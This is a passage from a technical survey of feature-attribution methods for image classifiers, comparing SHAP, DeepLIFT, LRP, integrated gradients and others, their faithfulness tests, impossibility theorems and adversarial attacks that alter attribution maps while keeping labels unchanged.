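The result is a coarse heatmap, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. The final ReLU removes evidence against the class, so the map has no negative values, and its values don't add up to the logit. The method needs one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer.

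Because the weights are gradients, saturation can distort them, so Jung and Oh replaced them with DeepLIFT contributions. Ablation-CAM instead removes each activation map in turn and measures the drop in the output. This avoids gradients but needs a forward pass for every map.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. It replaces a pixel or patch with a neutral value and records how far the logit falls:

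Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ set to its reference)

Occlusion takes one forward pass per patch. For the minimum of two inputs, removing either one brings the output from 3 to 0, so occlusion gives (3, 3), which adds up to twice the output. With a saturated function, it attributes too little and can give both inputs zero. The results also depend on patch size. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the main subject stood out only with the larger squares.

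LIME covers many patches at once. It turns random combinations of them off and runs the classifier on each altered image. It then fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

Σ_z π(z) · [S(h(z)) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here z is a setting of the switches, h(z) is the corresponding image, π(z) gives more weight to images close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the attributions of the patches.

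The minimum has only four switch settings. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit is g = −0.75 + 1.5z₁ + 1.5z₂. With both inputs present, this gives 2.25 instead of the true output of 3, so LIME doesn't guarantee local accuracy. A real image needs many more samples. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 to explain one MNIST digit, treating each pixel as a patch.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Each member gets the average amount they add when they join, over every possible order of joining. In the minimum example, the output is 3 with both inputs and 0 with one or neither. Whichever input joins first adds 0 and the other adds 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

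For n features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum is over all sets T of features that don't include i, and v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present. The first bracket is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the members of T come before i.

Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy local accuracy, consistency, and the condition that missing features get no credit. Consistency is the more important of the last two. It requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every possible set of other features.

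Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because they depend on every subset of the features, and an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels, has about 10²³⁶ subsets. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note that the problem is NP-hard in general, and they compare 24 algorithms that approximate the values or exploit a special type of model.

SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for Shapley values of a model's expected output. Their general-purpose approximation, Kernel SHAP, keeps LIME's regression but drops the penalty and uses one particular weighting. If k switches are on, the weight is

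π(z) = (n − 1) / [(n choose k) · k · (n − k)]

This weight is infinite when all switches are on or all are off, so the linear model must match the classifier exactly in both cases. For the minimum, the two coefficients must then add up to 3, and the best fit is (1.5, 1.5). The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it includes every subset, but with a random sample the map varies somewhat from run to run.

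Shapley values also depend on what "absent" means. Chen and colleagues distinguish three common definitions:

- Baseline Shapley values replace absent features with those of one reference.
- Marginal Shapley values average over replacements from a dataset, whether or not they fit the features that remain.
- Conditional Shapley values average only over replacements that are plausible given the remaining features.

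Computing marginal Shapley values can require running the classifier on strange composites, such as half of one photograph pasted into another. Conditional Shapley values avoid this but can assign importance to features that the model doesn't use. One model predicted mortality without using body mass index, but conditional values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure.

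### How DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values

In a linear model, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times its difference from the reference, which is what DeepLIFT's Linear rule assigns. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, observed that DeepLIFT's scores in any network are the Shapley values of a linearised version of that network. How well these scores approximate the Shapley values of the original network depends on how DeepLIFT's rules linearise it.

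Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, traced the error to individual units. Rescale treats a unit's weighted sum and its nonlinearity as two separate functions, computes exact Shapley values for each and multiplies them. The result may differ from the Shapley values of the combined function. RevealCancel treats the two steps together, but it computes exact Shapley values only for the positive inputs as one group and the negative inputs as another. It then divides each group's value among its inputs in proportion to their terms in the sum. RevealCancel is therefore exact when each group has one input, as in the minimum, but generally approximate when the groups are larger.

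They also tested the rules on ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), a function small enough that its Shapley values can be computed exactly. Over 100 random inputs, a modified RevealCancel rule came much closer to the exact values than Rescale did, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. Although this is a toy function, the result suggests that Rescale, the rule in most current software, approximates Shapley values less well than RevealCancel. The error is also systematic. Running DeepLIFT again returns the same scores, so repeated runs don't reduce the error the way more samples do in Kernel SHAP.

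A user study by Lundberg and Lee also supports Shapley values. Participants read that three men had earned $5 together because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the second answered four and the third none. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In this task and a second one, participants' answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or the version of DeepLIFT that existed then. This is evidence about what people consider a fair division, and it doesn't show how an image classifier uses its pixels.

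### Averaging over many references

DeepLIFT SHAP, also called DeepSHAP, runs DeepLIFT once for each image in a set D of references and averages the maps:

Rᵢ = (1/|D|) Σ C(xᵢ→S), summed over the references x⁰ in D

The original version of Deep SHAP, from 2017, used the average of the dataset as its single reference. Chen and colleagues proved in 2019 that getting marginal Shapley values requires computing the attributions for each reference and then averaging them, instead of averaging the references first.

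The function ReLU(x − 1) shows the difference between averaging attributions over several references and using the average reference. At x = 3 its output is 2. At references 0 and 2 its outputs are 0 and 1, so the attributions are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. At the average reference, 1, the output is 0, so the attribution is 2. The output at x = 3 minus the average output over the references is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which matches only the averaged attributions. However, the proof concerns exact Shapley values. If DeepLIFT computes the attribution for each reference, averaging doesn't remove its approximation error.

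Chen and colleagues compared a black reference with 1,000 random training images on a CIFAR10 classifier with 75.56 per cent accuracy. Dark parts of the image got little attribution with the black reference and much more with the random ones. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) reports the same bias in integrated gradients. The CIFAR10 experiment confirms that a single reference lowers the attribution of pixels that resemble it, but it doesn't establish that the extra attribution is in the right places. Using 1,000 references also takes 1,000 DeepLIFT runs instead of one.

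The set of references also determines which comparison the map explains. In the 2021 paper, a model predicted the mortality of a 74-year-old man. His age and sex dominated the explanation when the references were the general population. When the references were other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his physical activity mattered much more. By the same logic, a photograph of a cat should get a different map when the references are all photographs of dogs than when they are arbitrary photographs.

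According to Captum's documentation, *deep lift shap* also assumes that the input features are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

### When the methods coincide

Several of these methods give identical maps under certain conditions. The simplest case is LRP and gradient × input in a ReLU network. Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that the denominators in the LRP rule cancel between layers. An active ReLU's activation aⱼ equals its input zⱼ, so without ε, the relevance that travels from unit k through unit j to unit i is

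(aᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ) · (aⱼwⱼₖ/aₖ) · Rₖ = aᵢwᵢⱼwⱼₖ · Rₖ/aₖ

The gradient is the product of the weights along each active path, summed over all active paths. If the backward pass starts with the logit, the last factor is 1 and the result is exactly gradient × input. If it starts with another amount, such as the probability, every score is multiplied by the same factor. The basic form of LRP therefore has the same fault at thresholds as gradient × input. The equivalence requires the denominators to include the biases, and it doesn't extend to LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

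Ancona and colleagues generalised this result by describing LRP, like DeepLIFT, as backpropagation with altered slopes. The methods differ in the number they use at each nonlinearity f:

- gradient × input uses the derivative itself, f′(z)
- ε-LRP uses f(z)/z
- DeepLIFT with Rescale uses (f(z) − f(z⁰))/(z − z⁰)

LRP's ratio, f(z)/z, is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (z, f(z)). This works for ReLU and tanh, which pass through the origin, but not for the sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful maps in networks with sigmoids. DeepLIFT and ε-LRP give the same attributions if the reference is zero, the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, because z⁰ is then zero at every unit.

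Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are harder to compare. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods agree when the model is linear. Sarpong and Commey credit Ancona and colleagues with a broader result, that Rescale converges to integrated gradients for small input increments, but Ancona and colleagues' paper contains no such theorem. The claim is true in a weak sense, since both methods reduce to the gradient times the difference between the image and the reference when the two are very close. However, a black or blurred reference is usually far from the image.

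The formulas imply that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale agree exactly in two other cases. The first is a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Each hidden unit's input changes at a constant rate along the straight path, so the unit's average derivative along the path equals Rescale's ratio. In deeper networks the two methods generally differ, because integrated gradients averages a product of slopes while DeepLIFT multiplies separate averages. The second case is a ReLU network without biases and with a reference of zero. Doubling the image doubles every activation and leaves the gradient unchanged, so integrated gradients, DeepLIFT with Rescale, ε-LRP and gradient × input all coincide.

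Real classifiers usually have several layers and biases, so agreement between methods has to be tested. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on most of their tasks, especially with simple models, and recommended DeepLIFT as a fast substitute. The exception was a recurrent text network whose units multiply activations. Their version of DeepLIFT used the ordinary gradient for multiplication, which can count the same effect twice. For ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) at (2, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), it gives attributions of (1, 1), which sum to 2 although the output is 1. The product rule from 2016 gives (0.5, 0.5), and integrated gradients gives (0.75, 0.25).

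### Completeness and implementation invariance

Since experiments can't easily separate a faulty map from a faulty model, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed judging methods by axioms. Completeness is their name for summation-to-delta. Integrated gradients satisfies it, and so does DeepLIFT if it has suitable rules for every operation.

Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function, and integrated gradients inherits the property. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, to the methods that comply. DeepLIFT doesn't. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

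f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two differ only in whether they subtract the 1 before or after the first ReLU. If x₁ is below 1, both output 0, and otherwise the subtraction gives the same result in either place. At (3, 1), both output 1. With a reference of (0, 0), Rescale works as follows:

- In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5. The attributions are 0.5 · 3 = 1.5 and 0.5 · (−1) = −0.5.
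- In g, the input to the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. The first inner ReLU rises by 2 and the second by 1, and the attributions are 2 and −1.

Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training could produce either network by chance, and that this shouldn't change the explanation. They say the discrepancy arises because the chain rule fails for finite differences. The ratios do cancel correctly in a chain of single-input functions, and the problem arises where several inputs meet in one unit.

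They make the same objection to LRP, but whether it holds depends on the version. With biases in the denominators, ε-LRP equals gradient × input here and gives (3, −1) for both networks, so it is invariant, but the attributions don't add up to 1. Without biases in the denominators, it gives the same attributions as Rescale, which differ between the two networks.

A defender of DeepLIFT can reply that the two networks compute their output differently, and that an engineer may want to see this. Invariance also doesn't determine which attribution is right. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and invariant, but they give (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) for the minimum. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective". The example of the two networks is also stronger evidence against Rescale than against DeepLIFT as a whole, since RevealCancel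 gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. But RevealCancel isn't invariant in general. For the maximum of three numbers built from pairwise comparisons, its scores depend on which pair the network compares first.

The reply works for an engineer studying one particular network, but is much weaker for a user or auditor. They will read the map as showing which pixels the decision depends on, and that dependence is the same in f and g.

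The table compares the methods as they apply to one image. "Complete" means the attributions add up to the change in output from the reference, and "invariant" means implementation-invariant, apart from sampling error.

| Method | Reference | Access needed | Cost | Complete | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | No | Yes |
| Gradient × input | Zero, implicitly | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Only in special cases | Yes |
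| Integrated gradients | Chosen by the user | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient evaluations | Yes, up to numerical error | Yes |
| ε-LRP | Zero, implicitly | All layers | One forward and one backward pass | Only in special cases | In ReLU networks, with biases in the denominators |
| DeepLIFT | Chosen by the user | All layers | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Yes, with suitable rules | No |
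| DeepLIFT SHAP | A set of images | All layers | One DeepLIFT run per reference | Yes, relative to the average output | No |
| Grad-CAM | None | One layer's activations and gradients | One forward and one partial backward pass | No | No |
| Occlusion | Fill value for the patch | Outputs only | One forward pass per patch, plus one for the original | No | Yes |
| LIME | Fill value for the patches | Outputs only | Often thousands of forward passes | No | Yes |
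| Kernel SHAP | One image or a set | Outputs only | Often thousands of forward passes, multiplied by the number of references | Yes | Yes |

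## How faithful the maps are when nobody tampers

An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on. For a photograph classifier, nobody has an independent record of what that is. If a map for "cow" highlights the grass, the map may be wrong, or the classifier may be relying on grass. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the image, the training data or the network in a way whose effect they can predict and checking whether the map matches the predicted effect.

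### Deleting pixels

In a deletion test, a researcher removes pixels in order of attribution and records how the output changes. If the map is faithful, removing the highest-scoring pixels first should make the logit fall quickly. Shrikumar and colleagues used this kind of test in their digit experiment, as did Kakati and Puhan in their 2026 test of their version of DeepLIFT.

When a test removes a pixel, it has to put something in its place, and the replacement can itself affect the output. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a network that tells cows from camels. Painting the sky a uniform colour makes the image unlike the training data, so the prediction may change drastically even if the sky was irrelevant to it. The choice of replacement can also change how two methods compare, as it did in Kakati and Puhan's test.

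*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that deletion tests also misjudge pixels that can stand in for each other. In the earlier example of the dog's ears, whichever ear the researcher removes first looks useless. DeepLIFT gives both ears credit, so the test can count against DeepLIFT in a case where it improves on the gradient.

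### Retraining without the deleted pixels

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which tests a network on the same kind of images it was trained on. The researcher sets the highest-scoring pixels of every image to a fixed value and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels held information that the remaining pixels did not. The test requires a lot of computation because it uses five training runs for each method and level of removal to average out chance.

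DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over many references, did badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy on CIFAR10 did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly, but removing the pixels that Grad-CAM highlighted lowered accuracy.

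This is weaker evidence against DeepSHAP than it looks. Pixel-level maps often scatter high scores over an object, so deleting the highest-scoring pixels leaves neighbours of nearly the same colour, while deletion based on Grad-CAM's coarse maps removes whole regions at once. Another method in the same experiment did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, and smoothing its maps brought it level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, with a 2026 workshop version) found that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps, as does ROAD, a 2022 variant that followed criticism of ROAR's fixed replacement value.

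A more basic difficulty is that a retrained network shows what information remains in the images, which may not be what the original network used. Suppose the original network relied only on feature x₁, and a new one reaches the same accuracy from x₂. Zhou and colleagues note that ROAR would then reject a map that correctly highlighted x₁. The 2018 paper acknowledges that if several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

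### Planting a known cue

A researcher can get around the missing ground truth by building a dataset in which only one cue predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of birds from easily confused species, 1,200 per species. They reassigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label, and then altered every image with a positive label in one of five ways: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. A network that is highly accurate on these images must be using the alteration.

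The measure was the share of attribution inside the region F where the alteration could appear:

Σ_{i in F} |Rᵢ| / Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

For a near-perfect classifier, the share of attribution in these regions should be close to 100 per cent. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks and kept the 70 per cent of runs that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, but not DeepLIFT. No method consistently came close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there.

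The methods often identified a watermark better when it was present than when its absence caused the prediction. A map for a "negative" prediction may therefore highlight parts of the bird that did not affect the prediction. During training, the networks came to depend more on the planted cue, but the share of attribution in the correct region rose only slightly or erratically, except for SHAP with watermarks.

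Random labels make this test convincing. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, the background matched the label perfectly, and its designers expected a correct map to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on it could be accurate using the animal alone or the background alone, so a map that highlighted the animal wasn't necessarily wrong. Their own test covers only artificial cues, and a method that finds a watermark could still miss a subtler cue. They recommend checking any method before using it, by training a network that has to use a known feature and seeing whether the map shows that feature.

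Bhalla and colleagues trace part of the problem to the classifier. They define the correct map as the smallest part of the image that carries all the information about the label, so that the rest carries none. They prove that an erasure-based method can recover this part from an ideal classifier if the part isn't redundant and erasing the rest doesn't affect the classifier. Their procedure, DiET, alternates between estimating the important region and tuning the network to ignore erasures elsewhere. The resulting maps matched approximate ground truth in constructed datasets. However, the maps explain a tuned copy that closely imitates the original network, which matters if someone needs to explain the original.

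### Randomising the weights

The weight test by Adebayo and colleagues, described earlier, checks only whether a map changes when the network loses what it has learned, not whether the map is correct. They randomised an Inception v3 network for ImageNet photographs in 17 steps, and repeated the test on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same throughout, but *When Explanations Lie* traced the lack of change when early layers were randomised to a bug in the code. It also confirmed that randomising the last layer leaves these maps unchanged.

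In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Gradient maps changed substantially. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input changed in sign but still showed the digit clearly enough for an analyst to mistake them for real explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues named DeepLIFT among the methods that approximate gradient × input, though they didn't test it. They showed that the structure of the image dominates such a product even when random numbers replace the gradient. DeepLIFT multiplies by Δxᵢ, which raises the same concern.

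Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, applied the weight test directly to DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP, again with an Inception network. They left out the final multiplication by Δxᵢ, so their maps showed the multipliers. Randomising the weights changed both methods' maps. For integrated gradients, leaving out the corresponding factor roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation. They argue that the factor has the same effect in DeepLIFT.

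DeepLIFT's multipliers depend on what the network learned, but the usual map multiplies them by each pixel's difference from the reference, so it can show the object's outline even if the network learned nothing. A recognisable outline is therefore no evidence that the network recognised the object. Including the difference is not a mistake, because even in a linear model a pixel's contribution depends on it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at the map both with and without this factor.

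Later work has made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain and guided backpropagation both passed. Binder and colleagues showed that SSIM is low between almost any two noisy maps, so a method can pass simply because its maps are noisy. A method that turned the weights into random noise would pass perfectly. Passing therefore doesn't show that a map describes the model correctly, although the test can reveal when a map ignores the model.

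Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a vision transformer that produces its own saliency maps. Randomising the weights changed the maps considerably, though the original and new maps were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. This result applies only to HiT's own maps, not to DeepLIFT maps of a transformer.

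### Why DeepLIFT escaped a wider failure

*When Explanations Lie* extended the weight test to methods, including DeepLIFT, that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. All of these methods except DeepLIFT produced maps that were largely independent of the later layers, which determine the final classification. For one photograph, a common version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

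The cause is a property of matrix multiplication. This version of LRP passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose two classes start with relevance (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every layer applies the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2):

- After one layer the vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.8.
- After two layers they are (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a similarity of 0.976.
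- After three layers they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a similarity of 0.997.

The two classes end up with nearly the same map. *When Explanations Lie* proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. The later layers can then only change the map's scale or sign. A negative entry can prevent this. If the second row is (−1, 2) instead, the two vectors stay at right angles no matter how many layers there are.

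DeepLIFT avoids this failure because negative weights flip the sign of relevance. The researchers tested this explanation by building a version of DeepLIFT without the sign flip, and it failed like the other methods.

They sent random relevance vectors backwards through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks for 200 ImageNet images and compared the results. For most of the failing methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99. The failing methods also produced almost the same map for a random class as for the correct one, with an SSIM near 1. The other methods, including DeepLIFT, scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

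The experiment used the inventors' DeepLIFT package. The Rescale versions in Captum and SHAP should avoid this failure for the same reason, since they multiply by the network's ordinary weights, which have both signs. The basic ε-LRP rule also avoided it, as expected, since it is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks. Avoiding this failure is an advantage of DeepLIFT over many related methods, but it shows only that the map responds to the later layers.

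Insensitive maps may still have uses. *When Explanations Lie* suggests that LRP maps of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease could be adequate, because local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain no competing object. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that such methods have helped detect spurious correlations. It proposes reading their maps as the input information used in a decision, not as pixel scores.

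### When methods disagree

Users rarely run any of these tests and are more likely to notice that two methods give different maps. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), the source of the low rank correlations mentioned earlier, included interviews with data scientists, 84 per cent of whom said they encountered such disagreements in their day-to-day work.

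Faithful maps can disagree, because the methods behind them may define a contribution differently or use different references. Methods that share a black reference can agree and still be wrong, because they will all assign no importance to a black cat. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a training objective. If a developer can train a network this way, an outsider shouldn't treat agreement as independent confirmation.

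Networks of equal quality can also differ in what they rely on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear (strongly correlated). The proof assumes only that equally good models rank the features in conflicting ways. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the next, so it can't be stable. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a map that changes after retraining may reflect a real change in the network.

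### The impossibility theorem

A theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, concerns a question that users often bring to a map: what would happen to the output if this feature changed a little? The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete, and it is also "linear": if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
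- The user can't rule out models that behave one way near the image and follow a different piecewise-linear shape further away. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough for this.
- The reference, or some of the reference set, lies outside the small range of feature values that the user is asking about.

Under these conditions, a user who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. Suppose the user wants to tell increasing models from decreasing ones. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of recognising an increasing model, and sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognising a decreasing one. Then specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, and random guessing already reaches this limit.

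Three functions of a single input show why:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 2)

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2)

h(x) = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2)

f and g are both 0 at the reference, x = 0, and both 1 at x = 3, so a complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x from 3 raises f and lowers g. h is 0 at both points, so x gets an attribution of 0, although h falls by 2 for every unit that x rises near x = 3. The gradients at x = 3, which are 1 for f, −1 for g and −2 for h, correctly measure the effect of small changes.

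Bilodeau and colleagues name SHAP and integrated gradients as methods that the theorem covers. The theorem as stated doesn't cover DeepLIFT, because it assumes that an attribution depends only on the function a model computes, and DeepLIFT's scores also depend on how the network is built. But DeepLIFT has the same problem. In the example, summation-to-delta forces it to give the same scores of 1, 1 and 0. The general proof uses sums of such one-input functions, and if a network computes each function in a separate branch, DeepLIFT gives exactly the attributions used in the proof.

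The theorem shows that methods which satisfy two popular requirements can still fail to answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

A worst-case theorem does not show how well such methods work on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, and sampled 20 test examples per dataset. They changed one feature at a time and tested whether its attribution predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but were also close to random guessing on images. The image result is limited to changes in single pixels, whereas a person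 looking at a heatmap usually wants to know about a region.

Users can still get reliable answers in some cases. Standard attribution methods correctly describe the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is enough for sufficiently small changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and testing the model directly. To find out whether a classifier responds to a watermark, for instance, one can vary the watermark's pixels and observe the output. For ten pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a specified level of sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this check is practical only for small, well-defined questions.

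## Changing the map by changing the image

Most tests of faithfulness use ordinary images. An attacker can instead search for an altered image that looks the same to people and gets the same label but has a very different attribution map. In the earlier example of the minimum of two numbers, changing each input by only 0.01 reversed DeepLIFT's Rescale scores. A classifier with thousands of ReLUs can contain many such switch points.

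### The search as an optimisation problem

Ghorbani and colleagues gave the attacker's problem a general form. Let I(x) be the attribution map of image x, δ the change to the image, and D a measure of how far two maps differ:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) over all δ

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class for x and x + δ

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, so the first condition keeps every value within ε of the original. The better-known attack on image classifiers is meant to change the label instead.

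An attack that keeps the predicted label the same can still change the logit. Suppose the logit for "dog" falls from 9 to 7, "dog" is still the top class, and the reference has a logit of 2. DeepLIFT's contributions must now add up to 5 instead of 7, so part of the change in the map correctly reflects the change in the logit. An attack is better evidence of a misleading map if it also keeps the outputs nearly constant.

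An attacker usually solves the problem in small steps. At each step, the attacker uses backpropagation to compute how fast D changes with each pixel, then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases D, without exceeding the limit. At the end, the attacker keeps the image with the largest D among those the classifier still gives the original label.

### Why the search needs a stand-in for ReLU

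If the map is a plain gradient, backpropagation can't guide this search in an ordinary ReLU network. A ReLU's slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it, so the gradient of a logit changes only when a unit crosses zero, and then it jumps. Between jumps, the map's derivative with respect to every pixel is zero, so it doesn't show the attacker how to change the image.

The usual remedy is to replace each ReLU, during the search only, with a smooth curve called softplus:

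softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

The slope of softplus, 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), rises gradually from 0 to 1, so every small change in z changes the gradient a little. The number β sets how closely the curve follows ReLU. The gap is widest at z = 0, where ReLU gives 0 and softplus gives about 0.69/β. A large β keeps the softplus network close to the original, but it also confines the bend to a narrow range around zero. Outside that range, small changes in z again barely affect the gradient, so the search has little information about how to change the image. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, raising β gradually during the search helped slightly but wasn't essential.

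After the search, the attacker runs the altered image through the original ReLU network. Both studies confirmed that the attacks also worked on that network, so softplus did not cause the changes in the maps.

Some maps change smoothly even without softplus. If a ReLU is off for the reference and on for the actual image, Rescale's multiplier is z/(z − z⁰), which varies with z. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, avoid softplus by explaining the logarithm of a class's probability instead of its logit. The gradient of that logarithm is the gradient of the class's logit minus an average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. These weights change with the image, so the search has a direction to follow. Standard vision transformers don't need softplus even when the logit is explained,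 because their activation function, GELU, is already smooth.

### Three attacks and a noise control

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote their paper in 2017 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and an average image as the reference. Their main classifier was SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and they used 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They took the absolute value of each attribution and scaled every map to add up to 1, so an attack couldn't succeed only by making the whole map stronger or weaker.

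They used three versions of D, and each gives a different attack:

- The top-k attack lowers the total attribution of the k pixels that originally scored highest.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, which is the average position of the pixels weighted by their attributions. In a row of three pixels with attributions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the centre is at position 1.5. Reversing the attributions moves it to 2.5.
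- The targeted attack raises the total attribution inside a region that the attacker chose.

The control experiment added or subtracted ε at random at every pixel. With ε = 8, about 3 per cent of the usual range of pixel values, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the noise overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average for all three attribution methods. A low top-1,000 overlap therefore does not prove that an image was attacked. The noisy maps still had much in common with the originals, since a typical ImageNet classifier takes about 50,000 pixels and two unrelated maps would share only about 2 per cent of their top 1,000.

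The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap and the rank correlation far more than noise did. No label changed, and the classifier's confidence didn't change significantly. The difference from noise was clearer in where the attributions went, because the mass-centre attack moved most of the map to another part of the image, while noise reshuffled attributions locally and left the map's overall shape largely intact. Ghorbani and colleagues judged that the shift of the centre matched the visible change better than their other two measures did.

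Integrated gradients was the hardest method to manipulate, on both ImageNet and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. This may be because it averages slopes along a path, so an abrupt change in one place counts for less. DeepLIFT was easier to manipulate, although it also compares the image with a reference. Ghorbani and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule, which gives the two inputs equal scores on both sides of the switch point in the minimum example, so their results don't show whether that rule would make DeepLIFT more stable.

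The evidence for the targeted attack consists of individual examples, because each image needs its own target region and an average would mean little. In one example, SqueezeNet correctly labelled a photograph "trailer truck" before and after the attack, but after the attack all three methods highlighted a cloud above the truck.

A gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image. The two maps differ because the function the network computes is sharply curved, so its sensitivity can change between the two points. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore did not conclude that the attribution methods were broken. That defence is sound for the gradient as a mathematical quantity, but it is less help to a doctor, who reads a highlighted region as a fact about the tumour, not about one exact set of pixel values.

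### Copying a chosen map

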